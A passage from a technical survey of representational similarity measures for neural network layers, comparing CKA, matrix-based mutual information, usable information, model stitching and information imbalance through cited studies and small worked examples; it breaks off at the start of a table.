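where K̃ and L̃ are K and L after centring, which makes every row and column average zero. Both formulas multiply the two layers' similarities pair by pair and add up the products, but they treat the result differently.

| Part of the formula | Order-2 mutual information | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Entries multiplied | Squared kernel values | Centred kernel values |
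| Divisor | Product of the two means | Product of the two norms |
| Last step | Logarithm | None |
| Score of a layer with itself | Depends on the layer and bandwidth | 1 |
| Lowest possible score | Can be below 0 | 0 |

The numerator of I₂ exceeds its denominator exactly when the squared similarities of the two layers are positively correlated across pairs of inputs. The score is therefore a kind of correlation between similarity matrices, expressed in bits.

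Much of the difference between CKA and information measures comes from the kernel rather than the formula. In the earlier three-bit example, recoding the layer (a, b) as (a, ab) lowered its inner-product CKA with (b, c) from 0.5 to 0. With a Gaussian kernel narrow enough that all its values are near 0 or 1, CKA stays at 1/3 and order-2 mutual information stays at 1 bit, because the recoding does not change which inputs share an activation. A narrow kernel also makes CKA saturate as mutual information does, since any two layers that keep all inputs distinct then have a CKA of 1.

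CKA and matrix-based mutual information also differ at large bandwidths, where the Gaussian kernel is approximately 1 − ‖rᵢ − rⱼ‖²/2σ². In CKA, centring removes the constant and dividing by the norms cancels σ, so the score approaches the value computed from inner products. For layers X and Y in the bandwidth table, that value is 0.02, while each layer still scores 1 against itself. Matrix-based mutual information includes neither step and approaches zero for every pair. An experimenter who is unsure about the bandwidth can therefore choose a large one with CKA, but not with matrix-based mutual information.

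### Networks compared with their own final state

Lyu, Wu and Du (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Greedy Layer-wise Training for Traffic Sign Recognition*, applied the matrix-based measure to pairs of layers from different stages of training. They wanted to know whether ordinary training, which adjusts all layers at once, still completes the layers in a particular order.

They trained two convolutional image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 for 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data). The final version of each network served as its reference. At epoch t they computed a cross-mutual-information matrix with the entries

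Gᵢⱼ(t) = I(layer i at epoch t; layer j at the end of training).

A diagonal entry compares a layer with its own final state. In both networks, the diagonal entries for layers near the input rose quickly to large values, while those for deeper layers rose much more slowly. Lyu and colleagues concluded that the layers settle in order from input to output during training. Raghu and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion with CCA.

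Lyu and colleagues used a Gaussian kernel and an order of 1.01. They set the bandwidth to the average distance from each input to its ten nearest neighbours in the batch, averaged over all inputs. This bandwidth grows with the activations, so a uniform change of scale during training could not have produced the result.

However, the entries are raw mutual information, and even fully trained layers differ in their mutual information with themselves. In the two-input case, a layer's mutual information with itself is 0.67 bits at a kernel value of 0.5 and 0.99 bits at 0.0625. The order in which layers settle should therefore be judged by how soon each diagonal entry approaches its own final value, rather than by its size.

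A second analysis followed the layers of VGG-16 without a reference network. Lyu and colleagues defined the distance between two layers at the same epoch as

D = 1 − I(X;Y) / max{H(X), H(Y)},

and used it to place the layers on a two-dimensional map. Of six layers that they tracked, the second, fourth, tenth and eleventh hardly moved during training, while the fifteenth and sixteenth moved substantially. This supports the first analysis.

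They describe D as a metric, which is true for Shannon's quantities but not for matrix-based ones. In the two-input example, D between a layer and itself is 0.18 instead of 0. The error can be larger with their choice of bandwidth. If all 100 inputs in a batch are equally far apart, the bandwidth equals that distance, every kernel value is 0.61, and D between the layer and itself is 0.44. Distances between inputs vary more in real layers.

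A related problem affects their plots of information against training time. They replaced the mutual information between successive layers with the later layer's entropy, which is equal to it when each layer is a deterministic function of the one before. This equality also fails for the matrix-based quantities. In the doubling example, the later layer has an entropy of 0.997 bits, but its mutual information with the earlier layer is only 0.809 bits.

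The experiment compares each network with itself later in training, so it does not test whether separately trained networks agree. Repeating it with a reference network trained from different starting weights would show whether the early layers settle on something that other networks also learn.

### Diffusion spectral entropy

*Assessing Neural Network Representations During Training Using Noise-Resilient Diffusion Spectral Entropy* (Liao, Liu et al., 2023) also computes entropy from eigenvalues, but first turns the similarities into a random walk. Each entry of the diffusion matrix is the probability of stepping from one input to another, and steps between similar inputs are more likely. The method raises this matrix to a power t, which corresponds to taking t steps, rescales the absolute values of the resulting eigenvalues to add up to 1, and computes their entropy.

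The power t filters out noise because it shrinks small eigenvalues much faster than large ones. With eigenvalues of 1, 0.9 and 0.1, the smallest makes up 5% of the total at t = 1 but only 0.5% at t = 2. The drawback is that t is another setting to choose.

For mutual information with class labels, *Exploring the Manifold of Neural Networks Using Diffusion Geometry* (2024) gives the formula

I_D(Z;Y) = S_D(Z) − Σ p(y) · S_D(Z | Y = y),

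where S_D is the diffusion entropy and the last term uses only the inputs with label y. The score is high if a layer spreads the whole data set out but keeps each class together.

Liao and colleagues found that this quantity rose while networks were learning to generalise and stayed flat while they overfitted. They also tested it on 962 models with known ImageNet accuracy. According to slides of the same title by Liu (2023), mutual information with the labels correlated strongly and positively with accuracy across these models (p < 0.001). This indicates that the measure is informative about a single network, but two networks with similar values may still work differently, since they could separate the same classes by different features.

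The formula works only for a variable with a limited number of categories, so applying it to two layers would require first clustering the activations of one. *From Layers to Networks* (2026) uses diffusion to compare networks more directly, with a multi-scale version of CKA.

### Comparing the predictions of linear readouts

Schütt (2024), in *Bayesian Comparisons Between Representations*, uses a kernel matrix to compare what two layers would lead an observer to predict. The observer attaches a linear readout to a layer, with random weights drawn from a Gaussian distribution. Each draw of the weights gives one prediction per input, so a layer with table of activations R produces a probability distribution over lists of n predictions. This distribution is Gaussian, with mean zero and covariance

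(1 − a) · n·RRᵀ / tr(RRᵀ) + a·I,

where I is the identity matrix, tr is the trace, and a between 0 and 1 sets how much of the variance is noise. The activations enter only through RRᵀ, the matrix of inner products between inputs, which is the linear kernel matrix.

Schütt then computes the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two layers' distributions. Suppose someone picks one of the two layers by a fair coin toss and shows the observer a single list of predictions from it. The divergence is the mutual information between the coin toss and the list. It is 0 bits if the layers' predictions have the same distribution and 1 bit if a single list is always enough to identify the layer. Its square root, the Jensen–Shannon distance, satisfies the triangle inequality, and a layer's distance from itself is zero.

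The distance is invariant to rotation and uniform scaling but not to shifts, because the readout has no bias term that could undo them. For example, if a neuron's activations on two inputs are 1 and −1, the readout's predictions for those inputs are always opposite, apart from noise. Adding 1 to both activations gives 2 and 0, so the readout predicts zero for the second input whatever its weight. CKA and the Gaussian kernel are both unaffected by this shift, which is one reason Schütt describes the new measure as stricter than existing ones.

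Saturation returns as the number of inputs grows, because a longer list of predictions makes any two layers easier to tell apart. Schütt compensates by increasing the noise with the number of images, using

a = bn / (1 + bn), with b = 1/100.

This gives a = 0.5 for 100 images and 0.67 for 200. The value of b came from a few examples. Schütt suggests less noise for fine distinctions and more for broad ones.

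On the layers of AlexNet and ResNet-50, the distance broadly agreed with CKA but was generally larger. It also varied less with the choice of images. Over 100 random samples of 100 images, its median standard deviation was 0.008, compared with 0.016 for CKA and 0.070 for RSA with a correlation distance. In another comparison, of AlexNet, ResNet-18 and a vision Transformer, neighbouring layers were usually close. The Transformer's layers formed separate clusters even though its blocks all have the same internal design, so the jumps between clusters must come from what the network learned.

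## Information that a restricted predictor can use

Schütt's distance describes a layer by what a linear readout would predict from it. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) builds the observer's limits into its definition of information. Exact mutual information assumes unlimited computing power, so almost any two wide deterministic layers share all the information there is. Usable information, also called V-information, counts only what an observer can extract with a limited set of functions, the predictive family V.

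### Entropy as the lowest achievable loss

A predictor in V reads a value of Z and returns a probability for each possible value of Y. If it gives probability q to the value that turns out to be correct, its loss is log₂(1/q) bits. The usable entropy H_V(Y|Z) is the lowest average loss that predictors in V can achieve, and H_V(Y) is the lowest they can achieve without seeing Z. Usable information is the drop in loss:

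I_V(Z→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|Z).

If V contains every function, these quantities equal Shannon's. For smaller families, Xu and colleagues require "optional ignorance", which means that if a predictor in V can return a particular distribution, V must also contain a predictor that returns that distribution for every input. This ensures that usable information is never negative.

The layer (a, ab) from the three-bit example, where a and b are each +1 or −1, has 1 bit of mutual information with b. But if V consists of logistic regressions, which turn a weighted sum of neurons into a probability, the layer has 0 bits of usable information about b. The bit b is +1 when the two neurons agree and −1 when they differ. No weighted sum of the neurons separates these two cases, so the best logistic regression gives both values of b a probability of one half. If the next layer multiplies the two neurons,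 its output is b, and the usable information rises to 1 bit.

Processing can increase usable information even though it cannot increase Shannon information. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that processing creates no information and only makes existing information easier to use. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. It has the same mutual information with the sender's plans as the decrypted text, but a reader without the key can use almost none of that information.

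The amount of usable information also depends on which variable is used to predict the other. Suppose one layer has a single neuron that outputs 0, 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, and another has four neurons, one for each value, with only the matching neuron on. Each layer determines the other, so they share 2 bits. Linear regression from the four neurons predicts the single neuron perfectly, but regression in the opposite direction explains only a third of the variance. Xu and colleagues give a more extreme example from cryptography, which relies on functions thought to be easy to compute and hard to reverse.

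Restricting the family also makes estimation easier. For linear regression with bounded weights and activations, Xu and colleagues prove that the estimation error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of samples. The guarantees for mutual information that McAllester and Stratos studied need exponentially many samples. Xu and colleagues' guarantee can still be loose. If no activation vector is longer than 1, the usable information is at most 0.72 bits, and with 98% probability the error is at most 0.55 bits for 10,000 samples and 0.055 bits for a million.

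### What one layer adds to another

In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) extended the definition to the information that a layer adds to a baseline the observer already has. They trained one predictor on the baseline alone and another on the baseline and the layer together. The difference between the two losses estimates the conditional usable information.

In a test on ELMo, a language model whose input layer represents each word without its context, the next two layers gave 0.20 and 0.16 more bits about a word's part of speech than the input layer did. The drop from 0.20 to 0.16 suggested that the information fades with depth. When the predictor could also use the input layer, the gains were 0.22 and 0.20 bits, so much of the apparent loss was information that the input layer already supplied.

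Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, use conditional information to define when two layers are alike. Let Z₁ and Z₂ be the layers, X the input and Y the correct label. The layers are functionally similar if neither adds anything to what the other tells about the label:

I(Z₂;Y|Z₁) = I(Z₁;Y|Z₂) = 0.

They are representationally similar if the same holds with X in place of Y. For deterministic layers with finite entropy, this means H(Z₂|Z₁) and H(Z₁|Z₂) are both zero, which is also the condition for an information ratio of 1.

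Representational similarity is functional similarity on the hardest possible task, reconstructing the input. It implies functional similarity on every task whose labels depend only on the input. Two layers can be functionally similar on one of these tasks without being representationally similar, because they can keep the same information about the label and discard different details of the input.

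To obtain a measure that depends on how a layer encodes its information, Almudévar and Ortega replace I with I_V in both definitions.

### Stitching one network to another

Researchers usually test functional similarity by stitching. They freeze the early layers of one network and the later layers of another, then train only a simple connector between them. If the combined network performs as well as the network that supplied the later layers, they count the layers on either side of the connector as compatible.

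Almudévar and Ortega express the result as usable information. Their family V contains the second network's later layers, applied either directly to Z₂ or to Z₁ through a connector. Then

I_V(Z₂→Y|Z₁) = max(0, L_stitched − L_original),

where L_stitched is the loss with the best connector and L_original is the second network's own loss. If these are 0.45 and 0.30 bits, Z₂ offers 0.15 usable bits about the label beyond those in Z₁. In practice, they divide the stitched network's accuracy by the original's and take the lower result of the two directions.

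Both directions of stitching matter because a layer can discard information. A layer's input can always be stitched into its output, since the layer itself is a perfect connector, but stitching the output back into the input can fail if information was lost.

However, equal losses do not show that the layers contain the same information. Suppose two networks classify pictures as cats, dogs, cars or trucks, each with 90% accuracy. Network A sometimes confuses cats with dogs and cars with trucks, while network B sometimes confuses cats with cars and dogs with trucks. In each network, the last hidden layer has one neuron for each predicted class and is followed by a linear classifier. Connectors can then stitch the networks in both directions without any loss.

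But A always distinguishes animals from vehicles, and B always distinguishes the two members of each pair that A confuses, so together they identify every picture. Each layer therefore has 0.47 bits about the label that the other lacks. The stitching formula gives 0 because no predictor in its family may combine the two layers. Almudévar and Ortega's proof that perfect stitching implies zero conditional mutual information does not account for this possibility, because it compares only the losses.

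The same example contradicts their claim that two layers which stitch perfectly on a detailed task must also do so on a coarser version of it. When telling animals from vehicles, A is right every time, but the network that stitches B's layer into A's classifier is right only 90% of the time. The claim holds if the definition uses full mutual information.

### Successful stitches between unrelated networks

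Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) show in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* that two networks can be stitched together even when they rely on different information. They trained networks on images of digits with coloured backgrounds, varying the data so that some networks could use only the digit's shape and others only the colour. When colour and digit always matched in the data used for stitching, the colour networks could be stitched into the shape networks at every layer they tried.

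Smith and colleagues then took the early layers from a network trained on plain patches of colour, with no digits, and the later layers from a network trained on grey digits. The stitched network classified the patches with 100% accuracy, while the digit network had an accuracy of 99.0% on its own task. They also used random noise. They chose ten random vectors, one per class, scattered 6,000 points around each and stitched these points into a digit network with full success.

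The connector only has to send each cluster to a region that the later layers assign to the right class. These results are consistent with the definition of functional similarity, which concerns only the label. When colour and digit always match, either one is enough to determine the label, so a successful stitch does not show that two networks detect the same features of the input. *Model Stitching* had already reported unexpectedly high accuracy for small image networks. Smith and colleagues recount that this happened even when a late layer fed a much earlier one.

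*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) traces part of the problem to how researchers train the connector. If they train it on labels or on the second network's outputs, it can succeed by exploiting quirks of the later layers. Training it to reproduce Z₂ directly can penalise differences that those layers ignore. The paper instead proposes training the connector so that the stitched network imitates the second network's activations from the connector up to the last hidden layer.

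### From conditional information to a score

For representational similarity, Almudévar and Ortega measure how well the functions in V can reconstruct one layer from the other:

S(Z₁→Z₂) = 1 − MSE / Var(Z₂).

Here MSE is the lowest mean squared error of any prediction of Z₂ from Z₁, and both quantities are summed over the neurons of Z₂. The result is the fraction of variance explained, usually written R². The final score is the lower of S(Z₁→Z₂) and S(Z₂→Z₁), so two layers do not get a perfect score just because one contains the other.

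They derive this formula from the conditional information

I_V(X→Z₂|Z₁) = H_V(Z₂|Z₁) − H_V(Z₂|Z₁,X).

They drop the last term on the grounds that the input determines Z₂ and leaves no uncertainty. That is correct for Shannon's entropy of a discrete variable. But they also assume predictors that return a Gaussian distribution with a fixed variance σ², and such a predictor has a fixed loss even when its mean is exactly right. This loss does no harm, because it occurs in both terms and cancels. What remains, in nats, is

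I_V(X→Z₂|Z₁) = [MSE(Z₁) − MSE(Z₁,X)] / 2σ²,

where the brackets after MSE list what the predictor may use. The second error is zero if V contains the function by which the second network computes Z₂ from the input. A linear family generally does not contain it, since a network is not linear.

The definition and the score can disagree completely. Let the input be the independent bits a, b and c, and let the two layers output ab and bc. The layers are independent, so linear regression from one to the other explains nothing and the score is 0. Regression on the input also explains nothing, because each product is uncorrelated with all three bits. Both errors in the formula are therefore equal, and the conditional information is zero in both directions. The layers are thus representationally similar under the definition, even though their score is the lowest possible.

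A different derivation avoids the problem. Xu and colleagues prove that for linear regression with σ² = 1/2, the usable information from Z₁ to Z₂ is

I_V(Z₁→Z₂) = Var(Z₂) − MSE

in nats. Dividing by Var(Z₂), the most that any predictor in this setting could achieve, gives the score without dropping a term. The score is therefore sound as normalised usable information from one layer to the other, although it does not measure the conditional information in the definition.

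### How the family determines the invariance

Let a and b be independent bits as before, and compare a layer that outputs (a, b) with one that outputs (3a, b).

| Functions in V | From (a, b) to (3a, b) | From (3a, b) to (a, b) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotations | 0.6 | −1 | −1 |
| Rotations with uniform scaling | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Linear maps | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A rotation cannot stretch one neuron and leave the other unchanged, and uniform scaling can only apply one compromise factor to both, but a linear map can do it exactly. Whether these layers are alike therefore depends on which transformations the observer can undo. The score is negative because a rotation's output always depends on its input, so this family violates optional ignorance. Adding constant predictions to the family would raise the score to 0.

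The scores in the table rise from top to bottom, and a short proof shows that a larger family can never lower the score. Let W be a family that contains V:

1. Every function in V is also available in W, so the lowest error under W is no higher than under V.
2. The variance of the layer to be predicted does not depend on the family, so the score in each direction stays the same or rises.
3. If neither of two numbers falls, the lower of the two does not fall either.

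The proof assumes that the experimenter finds the best function and measures its error on the same inputs. On new inputs, a larger family can score lower because it overfits. Usable information in general can also be lower for a larger family, even in theory, because the larger family may improve the predictions made without any input.

If the functions in V can absorb an invertible change to the predictor layer, the lowest error stays the same. For the score to stay the same when the predicted layer changes, the change must also preserve the ratio of error to variance. Rotation and uniform scaling do this, but other linear maps may not. For example, if a and b are uncorrelated and have equal variance, a layer that outputs a linearly explains half the variance of (a, b) but nine tenths of the variance of (3a, b). The score with linear maps is therefore not invariant to all invertible linear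 maps, even though it gives any layer and its linear image a perfect 1.

With linear maps, a network and its copy rescaled by neural teleportation score 1, so the measure passes the test that CKA failed. But rescaling a network can still change its score against a third network.

### Results for 12,459 pairs of layers

Almudévar and Ortega tested these ideas on 58 image classifiers with 14 architectures, five fully connected and nine convolutional. They trained eleven of the architectures on each of five data sets, from handwritten digits to small photographs in 200 classes, and the other three, which were larger, on ImageNet. They then compared the layers of every model with those of every model of the same broad type and data set, which gave 12,459 pairs.

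That total counts each comparison once in each direction and includes models paired with themselves. If those self-pairings used the same trained network twice, 353 pairs compare a layer with itself. The counts also imply one network per architecture and data set, so the grid apparently contains no two networks that differ only in their starting weights.

The difference between the two directions of stitching was most often near zero, but it was large for many pairs. Almudévar and Ortega attribute the small differences to neighbouring layers, which tend to be almost identical. For every pair, the reconstruction score rose from rotations to scaled rotations to affine maps (linear maps plus a constant), as the proof requires.

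To test the claim about coarser tasks, they used CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes belong to 20 broader groups. They kept the networks and trained new classifiers for the broad groups. Stitching was almost always at least as successful on the 20 groups as on the 100 classes. They attribute the rare exceptions to noise in training, which is plausible, but the example of cats and cars shows that some could be real.

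As the reconstruction score approached 1, the proportion of pairs for which stitching kept more than 95% of the original accuracy approached 100% in all three families. However, stitching also succeeded for many pairs with low reconstruction scores. *Not All Solutions Are Created Equal* (Braun, 2025) reaches a related conclusion by analysing deep linear networks, which can be similar in function without having similar representations.

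The theory guarantees successful stitching only at a score of exactly 1. Suppose the correct label is b, one layer outputs (10a, b) and another outputs 10a. The second layer explains 100/101 of the first layer's variance and the first explains all of the second's, so the score is 0.99. But the second layer has no information about the label, so a network stitched from it could predict the label no better than chance. The experiment suggests that the label information in trained classifiers rarely occupies such a small share of the variance, perhaps because training amplifies the directions that the classifier uses. A guarantee for scores below 1 has to account for how variance is distributed across directions. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) uses arguments of this kind to bound the error after stitching by the alignment of the kernels.

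All 58 models are supervised image classifiers and none is a Transformer, so how far the results extend to language models is an open question. The comparisons include pairs of different convolutional architectures and pairs of different fully connected architectures, but no pair has one of each.

### CKA as agreement between linear readouts

Almudévar and Ortega also hypothesize that familiar similarity measures each estimate usable information for the predictor family that matches the measure's invariance. They test this by correlation. With rotations and uniform scaling as the family, the reconstruction score predicted CKA with an R² of 0.937, RSA with 0.912 and SVCCA with 0.650.

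They attribute the low figure for SVCCA to the directions it discards. The choice of family may also be a reason. SVCCA is unchanged by most linear maps within the directions it keeps, so by their own hypothesis it should be compared with the affine score. A high correlation also does not make two measures interchangeable. For example, if one layer outputs a single bit a and another outputs four independent bits including a, CKA is 0.5 and the score with scaled rotations is 0.25.

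Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, derive an exact link between CKA and prediction. Let R and S be the centred activation tables of two layers on N inputs, and let z be a list of N target values, one for each input:

1. Fit a linear readout to each layer by rewarding agreement with z and penalising the squared size of the weights. The weights for R are then proportional to Rᵀz, so the predictions are proportional to RRᵀz. For S they are proportional to SSᵀz.
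2. Measure the agreement of the two readouts by the inner product of their predictions, zᵀRRᵀSSᵀz.
3. Average over random targets whose values have unit variance and are uncorrelated between inputs. The result is the trace of RRᵀSSᵀ, which equals ‖SᵀR‖².
4. Divide by the square root of the product of the two layers' agreements with themselves. The result is CKA with inner products.

CKA is therefore the normalised average agreement between the two layers' best readouts. If the penalty applies to the size of the predictions instead of the weights, the same steps give the mean squared canonical correlation for layers of equal width.

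The derivation also shows why CKA gives little weight to low-variance directions. In the layer (3a, b), the readout's prediction for the target a is nine times as large as its prediction for b, so the average mostly reflects agreement about a.

The average covers tasks whose targets are uncorrelated between inputs, so two nearly identical photographs are as likely to have opposite target values as two unrelated ones. Real tasks are seldom like this. Harvey and colleagues suggest that researchers could instead choose a fixed set of targets suited to the networks, and they give formulas for the targets on which two layers agree most and least.

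They also relate this kind of agreement between readouts to Procrustes distance, which is the stricter measure. If this distance is small between suitably normalised layers, their readouts must be close on average. But close readouts do not guarantee a small Procrustes distance when the difference between the layers' kernel matrices is spread over many dimensions.

### Choosing the family

The experimenter can change the score by choosing another family of predictors, which is an obvious objection to it. In Almudévar and Ortega's framework, this follows from defining similarity relative to the observer's capacity. Hewitt and colleagues take a similar view of probing, where researchers have long disputed whether predictors should be simple or complex. They treat the family as a hypothesis about how a network encodes something and want researchers to choose it for "theory-external reasons".

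The choice of function family can change which of two pairs of layers scores higher. With scaled rotations, the layers (a, b) and (3a, b) score 0.8, while two single neurons with a correlation of 0.95 score 0.90. With linear maps, the first pair scores 1 and the second still scores 0.90. The family of all functions gives a score of 1 to any two layers that keep every input distinct. An experimenter who can choose the family after seeing the results can therefore make almost any two such layers look alike.

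The choice of predictor family is easier to defend when something outside the measurement determines it. For a layer inside a network, the next layer is a natural guide because it begins with an affine map, so affine functions describe what it can compute in one step. Neural teleportation also supports this choice, since affine maps are the only one of the three families in the experiments that gives every network a perfect score against its rescaled copy. But a theorem by Kornblith and colleagues implies that an affine map can reconstruct any layer from almost any other layer that has at least as many neurons as there are input examples. The experimenter then has to test the map on new inputs or penalise large weights, which requires choosing the size of the penalty.

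Unlike a bin width, a predictive family at least has a meaning that researchers can debate. A report that two layers are 90% similar is incomplete until the experimenter names the family used to compare them. "These layers match up to a linear map" names the family, so it is a claim about the networks that others can check, and it remains true even if they prefer another family.

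## Information carried by nearest-neighbour ranks

Another way to measure the information two layers share uses only the order of distances within each layer, without a predictor. By this measure, two layers share information to the extent that inputs close together in one are also close together in the other. Glielmo, Zeni and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking the information content of distance measures*, turned this idea into a score called information imbalance. They used it to choose informative descriptions of atomic structures and of Covid-19 policies, and suggested that it could also compare the hidden layers of neural networks.

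### From distances to ranks

The calculation for two layers A and B and N inputs has three steps:

1. For each input, sort all the others by their distance from it in A, so that the nearest has rank 1 and the farthest has rank N − 1. Do the same in B.
2. Take the input's nearest neighbour in A and look up that neighbour's rank in B.
3. Average these ranks over all inputs and multiply by 2/N:

Δ(A→B) = (2/N) · mean(rank in B, given rank 1 in A).

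If the two orders are unrelated, the average rank is N/2 and the score is 1. If the nearest neighbours always agree, the score is 2/N, which is close to 0 for a large data set. A low score therefore means A is informative about B.

In the following example, A has two neurons and B has only the first of them.

| Input | Activations in A | Activation in B | Nearest in A | Its rank in B | Nearest in B | Its rank in A |
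|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | 0 | Input 2 | 1 | Input 2 | 1 |
| 2 | (4, 0) | 4 | Input 1 | 2 | Input 3 | 4 |
| 3 | (6, 20) | 6 | Input 2 | 1 | Input 2 | 1 |
| 4 | (9, 0) | 9 | Input 5 | 2 | Input 3 | 4 |
| 5 | (13, 0) | 13 | Input 4 | 1 | Input 4 | 1 |

The average rank is 1.4 from A to B and 2.2 from B to A, so Δ(A→B) = 0.56 and Δ(B→A) = 0.88. A predicts B better than B predicts A, because input 3 is close to inputs 2 and 4 in B but far from both in A. Exact mutual information would not show this difference, because both layers keep all five inputs distinct and their information ratio is therefore 1.

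With so few inputs, the convention for counting ranks affects the result. In *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations*, Umar, Nando Tezoh and colleagues (2025) count ranks from 0 and divide by N − 2 instead of N, which would give 0.27 and 0.80 here. With thousands of inputs, the two conventions give almost the same result.

Glielmo and colleagues interpret the scores for the two directions together. The layers are equivalent if both scores are near 0 and independent if both are near 1. If the scores are similar but between these extremes, the layers share part of their information. If one score is much lower than the other, one layer contains most of the information in the other. Usable information also depends on direction, but its asymmetry comes from the predictors.

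### From ranks to entropy

*Robust inference of causality in high-dimensional dynamical processes from the Information Imbalance* (Del Tatto, Fortunato and colleagues, 2023) links the score to information theory and uses it to find out which of two changing systems influences the other. If we fix one input and draw another at random, the distance between them in A and the distance in B are two random variables, so they have a mutual information.

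Now replace each distance by the fraction of inputs that lie closer, which is roughly the rank divided by N. Statisticians call the results, c_A and c_B, copula variables. This replacement is reversible, so it leaves the mutual information the same. Each copula variable is uniform between 0 and 1 and so has a differential entropy of zero, which leaves

I(c_A;c_B) = −h(c_A,c_B) = −h(c_B|c_A).

Del Tatto and colleagues modified this quantity because mutual information is symmetric, and they expected one distance to predict another better than the reverse. They also held that a good distance should above all place similar items close together, and they assumed that large distances carry no information. They therefore counted only pairs for which c_A is below a small threshold ε, and called the result restricted mutual information. Dividing it by ε and letting ε shrink to zero leaves the contribution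 of the closest pairs.

Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, use this limit as a measure in its own right, the conditional copula entropy:

CCE(A→B) = −lim h(c_B | c_A = ε) as ε → 0.

Despite its name, CCE is minus an entropy, so higher values mean that A is more informative about B. It is never negative, and is zero if being neighbours in A makes no difference to the distance in B. Suppose nearest neighbours in A always fall among the closest tenth of inputs in B, and are equally likely to be anywhere in that tenth. Then CCE is ln 10, or 2.30 nats, and information imbalance is 0.1.

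Information imbalance depends only on the average rank, while CCE depends on the whole distribution of ranks. If nearest neighbours in A always fell among the farthest tenth in B, CCE would still be 2.30 nats, but information imbalance would be 1.9. CCE therefore counts any dependable relationship, even one that places neighbours in A far apart in B. Glielmo and colleagues considered using entropy instead of the average and found that it made no substantial difference to their results.

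An inequality connects the two measures. Among all distributions of a positive variable with mean m, the exponential has the highest entropy, 1 + ln m. Since information imbalance is twice the mean of c_B, it follows that

Δ(A→B) ≥ 2·exp(−CCE(A→B) − 1).

For the closest-tenth example, the right-hand side is 0.07 and the score is 0.1. For unrelated layers, these values are 0.74 and 1. The bound is most useful when the score is close to 0.

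To estimate CCE from N inputs, Umar and Laio sort the ranks into about √N bins and compute the entropy of the histogram. The estimate cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of bins, which is 4.6 nats for 10,000 inputs. For two identical layers, the estimate equals this maximum, although the true CCE is infinite.

### What leaves the ranks unchanged

Both measures depend on the activations only through ranks, so their invariance class follows directly:

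1. The rank of input j as seen from input i depends only on whether j is closer to i than each other input is.
2. If a transformation replaces every distance d from i by g(d), where g is strictly increasing, all these comparisons come out the same, so the ranks do too.
3. The ranks therefore survive everything that leaves a Gaussian kernel unchanged (reordering, rotation and shifts), and also uniform scaling, which multiplies every distance by the same positive number.

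CKA with inner products has the same invariances. Other linear maps can change the order of distances. If we multiply the second neuron of A in the five-input example by 0.01, input 3 moves to (6, 0.2) and the ranks in A match those in B. Both scores then drop to 0.4, the lowest possible value for five inputs. Rank-based scores would therefore fail the neural teleportation test, as CKA did.

To leave Δ(A→B) unchanged, a change to layer B must preserve the whole order of distances, but a change to layer A need only preserve each input's nearest neighbour. For example, moving whole clusters of inputs further apart in A has no effect on the score, as long as every input keeps the same nearest neighbour.

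### What the experimenter still chooses

Computing nearest-neighbour ranks requires choosing a distance. *Maximally informative feature selection using Information Imbalance* argues that the choice matters little, because different distances agree more about near neighbours than about far ones. They can still disagree about which neighbour is nearest. If a layer's activation vectors for three inputs are (1, 0), (10, 0) and (1, 1), the nearest neighbour of the first is the third by Euclidean distance but the second by the angle between vectors.

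Another choice is the number of neighbours, k. Del Tatto and colleagues allow more than one and average their ranks. In the five-input example, k = 2 raises the scores from 0.56 and 0.88 to 0.84 and 0.92. With k = 4, every input is a neighbour of every other, so both scores are exactly 1 for any two layers. A larger k gives a steadier average but includes pairs that are less similar.

The set of inputs matters at least as much. If a data set contains every image twice, the nearest neighbour of each image is its copy in both layers, and both scores drop to their minimum however different the networks are. The number of inputs also matters, because an image's nearest neighbour among 100 images is usually much less similar to it than its nearest neighbour among 100,000.

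### Networks trained on noisy data

Umar and colleagues used information imbalance to study how wrong labels affect a network's hidden layers. They trained networks of many widths on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with ten sets of starting weights for each width, and compared every pair on 2,000 test images. The test error showed double descent. As the networks got wider, it fell, rose to a peak near the interpolation threshold (the point where a network can just fit all its training labels), and fell again.

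Information imbalance between the hidden layers of separately trained networks followed the same curve, so these layers differed most near the peak. In the widest networks, the imbalance between hidden layers approached zero even when many labels were wrong, but in the layer that produces the class scores it stayed higher when more labels were wrong. Hidden layers trained on entirely random labels were less informative than layers with random weights.

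These were measurements on trained networks. Umar and Laio wanted a case in which they could calculate the result exactly, and they relied on a formula that Umar and colleagues had derived for CCE. Suppose that each layer reduces to a single Gaussian number with variance 1, and that the two numbers have correlation ρ. Between two random inputs, the difference in B has variance 2. Between inputs that coincide in A, the variance is only 2(1 − ρ²). The divergence between these two Gaussian distributions is

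CCE = −½ ln(1 − ρ²) − ½ρ².

The first term is the Gaussian mutual information, in nats. For weak correlations, the second term nearly cancels it. At ρ = 0.5, CCE is 0.02 nats and the mutual information is 0.14, while at ρ = 0.9, CCE is 0.43 and the mutual information is 0.83.

For the networks, Umar and Laio used a simple regression task. Each input is a list of d random numbers, and the target is a fixed weighted sum of them plus noise. The signal-to-noise ratio S is the variance of the weighted sum divided by the variance of the noise. Two linear networks, each with one hidden layer, learn the same weighted sum from separate sets of n examples, with independent inputs and noise.

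If training starts from small weights, all the hidden neurons end up proportional to one weighted sum of the inputs, so the formula for single numbers applies. With α = n/d, the correlation between the two hidden layers is

ρ = S / (S + 1/(α − 1)) for α > 1,

ρ = αS / (S + 1/(1 − α)) for α < 1.

The fractions 1/(α − 1) and 1/(1 − α) measure how much training amplifies the noise. Near α = 1, the training inputs barely vary in some directions, and fitting the targets there requires large, arbitrary weights. The second line has an extra factor α because a data set with too few examples covers only some of the d directions, and two independent data sets cover different ones. The intermediate formula in the proof sums over the same directions for both networks, which would cancel this factor. The table gives some values.

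| Examples per input dimension, α | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 5 |
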